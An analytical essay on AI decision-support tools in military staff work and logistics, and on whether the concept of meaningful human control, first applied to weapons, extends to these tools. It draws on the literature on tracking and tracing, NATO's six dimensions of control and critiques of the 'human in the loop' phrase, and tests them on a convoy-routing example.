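# Human-machine teaming in military operations and meaningful human control beyond the use of force

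## What AI does for commanders short of weapons use

Armed forces use "human-machine teaming" to mean dividing a task between people and AI systems that depend on each other's work to complete it. Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned which weapons may select and attack targets on their own, and how much control people must keep over them. That debate produced the phrase "meaningful human control", which roughly means control by people who have the understanding, time and power to influence what a system does and who can be held accountable for the result. Besides choosing targets, headquarters staff read intelligence reports, draft plans, move fuel and spare parts, track their own units and write orders. AI tools now exist for all of these jobs, while a human officer still formally makes the decisions. As Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang argue in *AI in Military Decision Support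 Systems* (2024), attention to autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may have more influence.

### From an order to an action

The US Army uses the military decision-making process to turn an order into action. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way for commanders and their staffs to think through a problem, and names the field manual FM 5-0 (2022) as the doctrine behind it. The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of guides to Army doctrine, lists seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action (alternative plans the staff prepares for the commander to choose from), analysis of these plans by war-gaming, comparison, approval, and production of orders. The sequence dates back to at least 1997, when a diagram in the Army manual *Staff Organization and Operations* showed the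 same steps, with warning orders between them so that subordinate units could start preparing before the staff finished the plan.

In war the steps run as a daily cycle. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) matches them to a division's calendar. A daily update briefing repeats the mission analysis, a working group develops courses of action, another briefing supports their approval, short daily orders carry the decision to the units, and an assessment group reports how conditions are changing. Staffs are usually short of time. An Army lessons-learned handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, notes that units with little time to plan often skip steps, and that observers of both training and operations have seen a significant loss of the ability to plan in detail. Staffs under this pressure have an obvious reason to want software that works faster than they do.

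An unusually detailed wartime example of such software comes from U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and patients for all American forces. During Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran that began in February 2026, the command placed data scientists and engineers beside its operators and told them to deliver a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. According to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, they produced about 33 applications in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

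One of those tools is for the earliest stage of the process, when a staff collects information relevant to its mission. The command's political adviser was receiving a stream of State Department cables, and people had to sift through hundreds of pages as they came in. The specialists built a program that searched the cables and summarised the ones likely to affect transport, such as those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country.

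In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, what the enemy has and what its own forces can do. The main American software for this is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to sort drone video by machine, and now brings satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship positions and classified reports into one interface. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials who say the military uses it to process about 6 million pages of text a day. The Marines have also replaced their manual procedure for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so units now send reports through the same platform their headquarters uses to read them.

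Next the staff drafts its courses of action. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews the uses of AI that governments and vendors propose for this work. These include generating courses of action and searching them for weaknesses, planning the resupply of a whole theatre of war, and organising the response to mass casualties. Some of these products exist and others are proposals. The company DEFCON AI, for instance, markets a platform on which logisticians model a disrupted supply chain and compare ways around it, and the US Air Force has run trials of AI in planning. According to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), Samuelson had earlier described how Transportation Command used AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task without a prompt for each, to assess airfields after Spain blocked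 access early in the Iran operation.

The staff then war-games each option against the enemy's likely reactions and compares the options. The French firm Thales sells a tool called Anticipe that combines war-gaming with machine learning. The evidence for AI is thinnest at this stage. Probasco and colleagues distinguish forecasts based on physical laws, such as the impact point of a ballistic missile, from forecasts of what people will do. Even the weather, despite long observation and good measurements, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead. An opponent's next move is far harder to predict, and more data cannot remove all of the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues also cite research that found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, had been adequately validated. An estimate of a plan's chance of success therefore deserves much less weight than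 a count of working trucks, even when both appear on the same screen.

The Army now forecasts readiness too, rather than just counting working trucks. DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026) describes Weapon System 360, a platform that combines data on supplies, repair parts and industrial capacity to project how ready a given unit will be. Lieutenant General Chris Mohan, who heads Army Materiel Command, calls this a shift from looking at whole fleets of equipment to looking at units, and the Army claims that weeks of manual work now take minutes. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the armed services, is trying to forecast demand for food, medical supplies, clothing and construction equipment. DVIDS's *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (2026) gives the agency's target as 85% accuracy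 in planned support by September 2026.

Medical and personnel uses are more modest. Forecasting demand for medical supplies is a logistics job. For decisions about patients, Probasco and colleagues cite In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA that aims to help people choose whom to treat first in an emergency. In personnel work, BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that early users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, praised it for drafting award packages (the paperwork that recommends someone for a decoration), memos and slides. It also reports doubts from service members who saw little use for the portal beyond office work.

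After the comparison, the commander approves a course of action, even when software has helped the staff prepare it. The staff then writes the orders. A general chatbot could help draft them, but ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work only, intended for tasks such as summarising guidance, drafting procurement documents and helping with planning. It therefore can't be used for most operational orders. This restriction will probably be loosened, since officials said in September 2026 that they would also bring the strongest commercial models to the secret and top-secret networks.

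Once orders are out, the staff monitors how they are carried out. At Transportation Command, General Randall Reed could ask a tool each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary of movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson told Vincent that four or five people used to spend hours on it. According to The Vanguard USA, other tools combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand and filled gaps in fuel and aircraft maintenance records. About half of the 33 tools are still in use. These claims all come from one official, without independent confirmation of the count or the time saved. DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) reports Reed's warning that an enemy could manipulate the tools' algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

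### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

All of these are AI decision-support systems, which use AI to collect or analyse information, make predictions or recommend actions, but leave the decision to a person. Decision-support software is decades old. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using fixed rules that always produce the same output from the same input. Systems that learn from large amounts of data adapt better to new conditions, but their users often cannot follow how an input led to an output. The same review sorts the systems by function. Some describe, like Reed's morning summary, some predict, like the forecasts of unit readiness, and some prescribe, by recommending a course of action. Many do more than one of these, and a user may not notice when a description has turned into advice.

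Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Probasco and colleagues make the same distinction. They count as decision support only cases where a human uses AI to make a decision, and they exclude physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds or flying a swarm of drones.

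The line between weapons use and other support for commanders is clearer for functions than for products. Maven, for example, handles situation reports and cargo data, but the Pentagon's AI chief also credits it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Supply and transport decisions also eventually affect combat, because they determine which units have ammunition and where. Nadibaidze and colleagues call this a "cascading effect". They also question the word "support" because it assumes that the system helps, while in some of the cases they review, the system seems to have weakened the human role.

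Military writers describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Siegel, writing for the defence site Warrior Maven in 2026, takes the definitions from Eric Jensen, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot decide without human input, on the loop if the machine decides while a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if the machine acts alone. Jensen was discussing weapons, but the terms also apply to staff work. When software distributes intelligence reports, an analyst who must release each one is in the loop, and an analyst who watches the software release them and can stop it is on the loop. If nobody watches, the human is out of the loop. Critics object that the terms describe a person's place in the process but not how well that person can judge anything from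 there.

### Teammate or tool

The word "team" implies a closer relation than "decision support". People who speak of human-machine teams mean that the human and the system depend on each other, adjust to each other and work towards the same goal. For example, a planner needs the system's forecast to finish on time, and the system needs the planner's data and corrections to produce a useful forecast. The planner learns which questions the system handles badly, and the system's output changes with feedback. A spreadsheet is not a teammate in this sense, because it does only what the planner has specified.

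Testing software alone would miss failures that arise from how people work with it. A model can score well in a laboratory and still make a headquarters perform worse if the staff cannot tell when it is wrong, or if they stop doing the checks that used to catch errors. Probasco and colleagues are wary of companionable machines, but they still want commanders to ask about the capabilities and limits of "the human-machine team as a single system".

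Critics of the word "teaming" accept joint testing but object to the idea that a machine shares a goal. A staff officer holds a mission's goal in that she can weigh it against other things, notice when the plan no longer serves it, and say so. Software pursues an objective that somebody set for it, so on this view the seemingly shared goal belongs to the commander and the developer, and the machine is their instrument. The same applies to duties. An officer who keeps a serious doubt to herself has failed in her duty and can be called to account by her superiors, whereas a program that leaves out a warning has malfunctioned and cannot be blamed. Nadibaidze and colleagues lean to this side when they borrow the phrase "epistemic tools", meaning instruments for finding things out, and call machines "agents" only in a technical sense.

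The critics also have a practical worry, that operators would use AI systems for tasks on which nobody had tested them. Early demonstrations of products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, presented something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts, analyses intelligence, writes courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues expect the conversational interface to encourage operators to think of the system as a companion, and people ask companions for help with whatever comes up.

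Much of the dispute over the word "team" goes away when the elements of its meaning are considered separately. An observer can check whether a human and a machine depend on and adjust to each other without settling whether the machine has goals of its own. A definition based on mutual dependence, like the one given at the outset, is therefore still useful for design and testing, and it does not imply that the machine has purposes or duties. A real disagreement remains over authority.

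If the system is a tool, authority stays with the person using it. Its output has the same standing as a map or a calculation, and the officer who relies on it is responsible for doing so. This arrangement is clear and works for the summary of a cable, but it works less well for a chain of automated steps that no officer reviews one by one, because the supposed user may not know what the tool has done. If the system is a teammate, the commander has delegated part of the work to it, and the staff needs rules on which part, within what limits, when the system must hand the task back, and who may overrule it. But when people delegate to each other, some responsibility passes with the work. A captain who takes over a task can later explain why she did it badly. Software cannot take responsibility in this way, so every task given to a machine still needs a named person to answer for it, whether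 the staff calls the machine a tool or a teammate.

Within half a year, the Defense Logistics Agency has described AI as both a tool and an employee. In April 2026 its director, Lieutenant General Mark Simerly, reassured employees that "Technology is a tool, but our people are the advantage we have". By September, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) was reporting that nearly 200 AI agents already ran autonomously there. "Employee" suggests someone with a supervisor and a job description. For a commander waiting on supplies, it matters whether each agent has these, and above all whether a particular person notices when one goes wrong.

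### How widely forces use it

The firmest figures come from US officials, who have an interest in showing progress. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. In May 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had about 1.5 million AI users, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). In September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) also cites an earlier official figure of 100,000 agents that personnel had built on the portal.

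*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day after that article, reported a higher figure from a top official. The two figures conflict unless the officials were counting different things, because the portal cannot have had more users in one week than in its entire history. Mazol's figure comes with a stated total and is safer to use.

Maven has fewer users and is more closely tied to operations. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, and he linked the increase to the Iran war. Some 5,500 people in the Marine Corps used the system in one month that summer, and on 1 October the Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. The Pentagon had already decided to make Maven permanent. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report,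 describes a letter of 9 March in which the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a status that brings stable long-term funding. Maven began as an intelligence system, but according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the department now also finds uses for it in logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting.

Most people who work with military AI use it as software on a screen, but supporting software receives only about 9% of the American AI and autonomy budget for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) puts that budget at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels and $1.2 billion for supporting software. User counts are also an imperfect measure, because a clerk who formats slides and a planner who reroutes an airlift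 each count as one.

Other armed forces are moving the same way, though they have mostly disclosed intentions and purchases. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. Documents collected by Probasco and colleagues include a Japanese plan to speed up decisions with AI by 2027 and Chinese army tenders for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders and for "human-machine teaming software".

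### Two seconds to downgrade a secret

An AI tool used in the Iran war shows how much can depend on AI that does not fire weapons. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described the tool to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 May 2026.

Conley said that on the first day of the operation his people realised that their MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones that crews fly from ground stations, and other aircraft were at serious risk over Iran. National intelligence agencies had information about the threats, but it was classified Top Secret, and the crews needed it at the lower level of Secret. Someone had to convert it and pass it on, and it took 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit or ground station. A small team of AI and technical specialists then automated the job.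 With AI "bots", nine crew members could convert the relevant data to Secret and make it available to aircrews in two to three seconds. Conley described the arrangement as putting humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time".

Speed matters because a crew that learns of a missile battery half an hour late may already have flown into its range. Conley told the senators that his command has data indicating that the tool saved "a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many aircraft it saved, or how many of them an ordinary warning would have saved anyway. The gain in speed is more plausible than the claim about aircraft, because a commander can time a transfer directly but can only guess how many aircraft would otherwise have been lost.

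Nobody can read a Top Secret report, compare it with the Secret version and approve the release in two or three seconds. If the times are right, people exercised judgement at another stage. They may have done so beforehand, when the team decided which kinds of data the bots could convert and what they had to remove. This is prior control, which people exercise before a system runs by setting its limits, permitted actions and stopping conditions. Someone may also have been watching the flow and able to shut it off, but only after the first bad release had gone out.

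The software may leave in a detail that reveals how an agency obtained the information, and the agency could then lose its source. It may also remove too much and send the crew an incomplete threat picture. The second mistake is harder to catch from a ground station, because an area where the software has wrongly deleted a missile battery looks the same on the crew's map as an area without one.

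## What meaningful human control means

Whether people controlled the tool that downgraded secret reports over Iran depends on what counts as control. Diplomats faced the same question about weapons more than ten years earlier and adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", which people have since also applied to software that doesn't fire weapons.

### From a campaign to a general idea

The British campaign group Article 36 was the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control", in a 2013 report on the United Kingdom's approach to autonomous weapons, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes two premises behind the phrase. The first is that letting a machine apply force with no human control is ethically and legally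 problematic. The second is that some human control is worthless. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, decides nothing, and the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such cases.

In May 2014 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, held their first talks on autonomous weapons, and "meaningful human control" became a major theme. According to Abbink and colleagues, many states liked the phrase because they could support it without giving up every autonomous function, ministers and the public could understand it without technical training, and nobody had to define "autonomy" first. But without a definition, the phrase is hard to apply. Horowitz and Scharre warned that it might be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and they found its supporters divided over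 its purpose. Some saw it as a design principle that would help armed forces obey the existing laws of war. Others wanted a separate requirement, under which a weapon could be illegal even if it complied with every existing rule.

Horowitz and Scharre's own version has three requirements: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful, and the military has tested the weapon and trained the people who use it. Machines can still play a large role in supplying information. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide, yet Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. This matters for staff work, where commanders learn much of what they know about distant units from screens.

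States still haven't agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four proposals in *The End of the Loop* (2026). Three of them, from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, require that a person can intervene while the weapon is operating. The fourth, from Horowitz and Scharre, doesn't, and DiNapoli sides with them. He calls control meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". He thinks engineers can supply much of this in advance through design and testing, as long as stronger control at one stage makes up for weaker control at another. By his definition, even a gun that automatically fires at incoming rockets can be under human control, because its programmers' judgements are built into it. Staff software that finishes its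 work in two seconds could also meet his definition, though it would fail any test that requires a chance to intervene.

The term has moved well beyond weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that people in many fields now use it for the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps, which are harmful outcomes for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Abbink and colleagues introduce a handbook that applies it to automated vehicles, care robots and decision support. One of their worries is recruitment software that steers its user's judgement. Using the term in these fields required an account of control that did not depend on weapons. Two groups of researchers have supplied one, the first from moral philosophy and the second from the study of how people operate machines.

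### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that a person is morally responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. This control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would make her do so in a wide enough range of situations. An agoraphobic man who knows he should help someone in trouble on the street but cannot leave the house does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be her own, in the sense that she sees the effects of her decisions and accepts that others may judge her for them. A brainwashed person does not meet this condition, even if she reasons well.

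Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of human decision-making and turn each half of the theory into a condition that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

Tracking is their name for responsiveness to reasons. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the result. They borrow the structure from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Take the claim that a certain bridge is standing. A system tracks this fact if two things hold:

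- If the bridge were down, the system would not report that it was standing.
- If the bridge were standing, the system would report that it was.

Both statements are about what would happen in other situations, so a run of correct answers does not prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

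The system must track reasons in the same way as facts, so that its behaviour would change to match if the people behind it had different reasons. Those people can include a designer, a commander or a legislator as well as the operator. Their reasons can also be bad. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the advantage it brings, is guilty because she has meaningful control of it.

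The other condition, tracing, adapts the idea that the process must be the person's own. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both parts of it:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge her for those effects.

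Responsibility for an outcome can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a user may have to check a system before relying on it, and its designers must not make that check needlessly hard.

The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a machine's limits exactly but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine because they were not properly trained. Together the two groups have the knowledge and acceptance that the condition requires, but no individual has both, so the machine is not under meaningful human control.

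Understanding a system here means knowing what it does, without having to know every line of its code. DiNapoli makes a similar point with an example from astronomy. Kepler used observations to work out how the planets move, decades before Newton explained why. Extensive testing can give a commander this kind of knowledge about software whose inner workings nobody can follow.

A harder problem is that the account doesn't specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say the answers depend on the context and its norms. Two officers could therefore agree on every fact about a logistics program and still disagree about whether it meets the tracking condition, because one thinks the program should consider civilians along the road and the other thinks that is the convoy commander's job.

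### Six dimensions of control

A team that has to build or test a system needs something closer to a checklist. Boardman and Butcher produced one for a NATO exploratory team on human control of AI. They looked at control from the user's seat and divided it into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, restate:

- Freedom of choice is the degree to which the user can choose among all the courses of action available.
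- The ability to affect the system depends on the controls that let the user change its behaviour, either as it runs or by setting limits in advance.
- Time has to be long enough for the user to take in information, decide and act.
- Understanding of the situation means a picture accurate enough for an informed choice.
- Understanding of the system covers its current state, the origin and quality of its information, and the rationale for its recommendations.
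- The ability to predict means knowing how the system will behave in different circumstances and how its surroundings will affect it.

Each is a matter of degree and can change during an operation. A planner who understands the software well may understand it less well after an update.

A later NATO research group, HFM-330, spent four years on the subject and built its working description on these six dimensions. Humans have control under this description if they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, immediately or in the future. Boardman and Butcher's earlier wording had tied control to "the best possible operational outcomes". The group sensibly dropped this, since a commander can be in full control of a plan that fails. Neither version mentions moral reasons or blame. The group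 also drafted sample design requirements from the dimensions and left the thresholds blank for each project to fill in.

Meaningful control is easy to confuse with several related terms, such as "effective human control". Boardman and Butcher use "effective" for control that makes a system perform well and achieve its military purpose, and "meaningful" for control that satisfies legal and ethical obligations. The same measures often serve both aims, but the two can conflict. For example, a headquarters might deliver fuel fastest by letting software dispatch trucks unchecked, but then no officer could explain why one unit got none.

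"Nominal human control" means that a person is in the process but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish warn that organisations may include such people mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame when a system fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the second role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) write that discussions of AI often treat "oversight" and "control" as the same thing. They also distinguish prior control from control in real time. In some military settings only prior control is possible, because the enemy has jammed communications, the system must respond too quickly, or one person would have to watch too many machines.

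The rough definition of meaningful human control given at the start combines the two accounts. The understanding, time and power it requires come from the six dimensions, and the requirement that someone answer for the result comes from tracing.

### DiNapoli's case against the loop

The phrase "a human in the loop" is much older than any of these terms. DiNapoli finds it in a 1965 study for NASA that divided control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. Officials still use the phrase to reassure the public about military AI, and DiNapoli gives four reasons why the Pentagon should stop using it.

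DiNapoli argues that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on. If the process is only managing speed and distance, she is on the loop, because she only watches. The downgrading tool is ambiguous in the same way, depending on whether the process includes setting its rules. DiNapoli is right, but his own proposal has the same problem. He would ask how far humans control a "hybrid" system of people and machines, and someone still has to say which people and machines belong to it. Stating the boundary each time would remove most of the confusion, whichever terms are used.

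A more serious problem is that "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. DiNapoli cites three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting the machine's errors, slowing it down, taking the blame, and being a "warm body" whose job somebody wanted to preserve. A person in any of these roles counts, so the phrase does not distinguish an analyst who reads each report from one who clicks through a hundred of them. It is still a useful rough description of whether the software can act without a person doing something first, but it is inadequate as a requirement.

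DiNapoli also objects that talk of loops directs attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. His example is the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors and injured 48. The Navy blamed the crew's complacency, overconfidence and poor procedure, and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, another station could take over the steering unilaterally, and when control shifted by accident, nobody on the bridge understood what had happened. The people who developed and deployed the system have faced no known consequences.

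The *McCain* had ordinary automation, and a single accident can't show how often investigators overlook designers. Still, the argument probably applies more strongly to AI decision support than to ship steering, because a developer's choice about how to weigh speed against danger affects every recommendation the software makes. A description of the loop is therefore incomplete, though not necessarily false, and a staff can record both who approves a plan and who set the weights.

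Finally, DiNapoli objects that the metaphor puts the machine in the centre and fits humans around it, when war is a human activity and AI should remain a tool. This is his least persuasive argument. It concerns emphasis, and he does not show that this emphasis has led any commander or engineer to make a worse decision. Someone writing safety rules may have good reason to start from the machine and ask what it could do unsupervised.

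DiNapoli directs his criticism of the loop at military AI in general, but he recommends meaningful human control only for targeting. He takes no position on whether the Pentagon should require it in logistics, training or administration, which he says "appear less problematic". A supply convoy is a fair test of how the concept works outside targeting.

### Two minutes to choose a road

Suppose a captain in a brigade's support battalion has to send twelve fuel trucks to the front before dawn. An AI system has ranked three routes: a highway that takes three hours, a forest road that takes five and a mountain track that takes eight. Her screen shows an arrival time and a risk score for each. She has two minutes to approve one before the convoy loses its departure slot, and the next slot is six hours later.

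The brigade's operations officer, a major, tested the software for months and knows where it tends to go wrong. That afternoon, before she sat down, he barred every road through a village full of refugees, because a military convoy might draw fire onto it. He also set the software to discard any route with a bridge that engineers had not inspected in the past six hours. He signed for these settings and knows he will have to answer for them.

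Boardman and Butcher's dimensions come without a scale, so the scores for the captain are matters of judgement.

| Dimension | What the captain has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Three routes or a six-hour wait, but no road that the software left out | Medium |
| Ability to affect the system | She can reject the ranking but cannot change its limits or correct its data | Low |
| Time | Enough to read three lines, too little to call the engineers at the bridge | Low |
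| Understanding of the situation | She knows who needs the fuel and when, but not how old the road reports are | Medium |
| Understanding of the system | She does not know what goes into the risk score | Low |
| Ability to predict it | She could not say how the ranking would change if the enemy moved | Low |

Averaging the dimensions would overstate her control, because they depend on one another. Three options are of little use to her when she has no way to tell them apart, and in practice she will approve the highway almost every time. Her control is close to nominal, though she can still stop the convoy if she happens to have information the software lacks, such as a driver's report that the highway is flooded.

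To check for tracking, an assessor would change one thing at a time and see whether the ranking follows. If the refugees moved to another village and the major barred that one, the routes should change. If the bridge inspection lapsed, the highway should disappear from the list. If tests confirm both, the software responds to the facts the major told it to monitor and to his reason for sparing the village. But suppose the software learned its risk scores from past convoys, nearly all of which had armed escorts. If the score stays the same when the escort is removed, the software isn't tracking the danger to a convoy that travels alone. This would be true even if tonight's trucks arrived safely, just as the wolf program was unreliable even while its answers were correct.

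If we ignore that flaw, tracing is straightforward because the major understands the software and accepts that others may judge him for what it does. Nothing so far counts against meaningful human control of the choice of route on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, but the officer who makes that choice has hardly any such control on the six dimensions.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. If the major is removed from the example and the captain has forty minutes, full data, months of training and the power to change every setting, she scores high on all six dimensions. But the brigade's rules describe her approval as an acknowledgement, and she believes that a colonel at transport headquarters decides the route. The colonel agrees that the decision is his, but he has never learned the software's limits and overestimates its reliability. The captain understands the system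 but only the colonel accepts responsibility, so tracing fails as it did with the programmers and the commanders. A defender of the arrangement might reply that the captain was "in a position to understand" her role, since she could have asked. The wording allows that reading, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that control may be missing when poorly trained commanders don't see a system's actions as their own.

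Much of the conflict in the original case comes from scoring only the captain. The major had hours to think, knew the system well and could set its limits, so he scores high on those dimensions, but he scores low on understanding the situation when the convoy leaves. Boardman and McNeish would count his work, since they treat limits set in advance as a form of control. Scoring everyone who shaped the decision would show that the major exercised prior control and the captain added little to it. It would not settle who is accountable for the route, because none of the six dimensions measures accountability.

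If the bridge gives way under the trucks, investigators will find the captain's name on the approval. If the brigade wants her approval to work as a check, it has to show her how old the reports are and give her time to call the engineers. If it can't spare the time, it would do better to record the route as the major's decision and remove her approval button.

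## Whether the concept should apply beyond weapons

Writers on military AI disagree about whether meaningful human control applies to the work of the captain in the last example, who was sending fuel. If a captain approved an air strike in two minutes, from three lines on a screen, few people would call it meaningful human control.

### The argument for extending it

The case for extension rests on three premises and draws a conclusion from them:

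- AI-supported steps early in a military process shape the decisions that people make later.
- Formal authority to accept or reject an output does not guarantee real influence over the result.
- Lack of time, and software whose workings nobody can follow, weaken that influence in any task, with or without a weapon.
- People therefore have to secure control before the final decision, at the steps where software begins to shape it.

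An essay in E-International Relations (2022) supports the first of these by describing a decision as the output of a process. It discusses "decision points", moments when American staffs expect the commander to have to choose. The staff lists the options and the events that should trigger each one, then watches for those events during the operation. If software does the watching, it affects when the commander has to choose and what she believes is happening. Even if she chooses freely among the options, she may never hear of an event that the software missed.

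People can also have formal authority over a decision but very little influence on it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reviewed air defence systems, drones that circle until they find a target, and decision support for attacks. People kept a formal role in all three, but speed and complexity reduced the quality of the control they could exercise. Her evidence comes from targeting, but at least one reason for deferring to software applies equally to a transport officer. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an officer who wrongly overrides a recommendation takes the blame, but can blame the AI if she follows a bad one.

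Amoroso and colleagues call the wider requirement "extended meaningful human control". They model it on the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, under which people should be able to judge whether a weapon will keep to lawful targets and intervene if necessary. With decision support, the main danger is that the machine distorts what people believe, so the extended requirement covers different abilities. Without mentioning weapons, it requires decision-makers to be able to check whether the system's reports are true, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, estimate what would happen if they acted on them, and filter out what they don't accept.

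Time matters most in their account, and they distinguish inherent shortages of time from induced ones. A shortage is inherent when outside events set the deadline, such as when a nuclear missile will land less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when the organisation creates the pressure itself, for example because superiors expect staff to keep up with the software. An army can remove an induced shortage by changing its own rules, but it can only prepare for an inherent one. The difference also affects blame, since according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping legally required precautions.

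Amoroso and colleagues illustrate an induced shortage of time with Israel's alleged use of target-recommendation systems in Gaza, citing investigations that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. Anonymous sources told the magazines that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source complained that there was no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced. Another said that reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, just to make sure that the target was male. The reporting put the error rate at roughly 10%. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice, as described, violates the duty to take precautions in attack. They cite no reply from the Israeli military and no independent check of the figures, so the case illustrates how superiors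 could create a shortage of time but doesn't establish that Israeli commanders did.

The nuclear and Gaza examples both concern the use of force, so Amoroso and colleagues have extended meaningful human control from weapons only as far as software that advises on attacks. Applying it to fuel or medical supplies would be a further step. That step is plausible, since a headquarters can count processed supply requests as easily as targets, but Amoroso and colleagues give no example of it.

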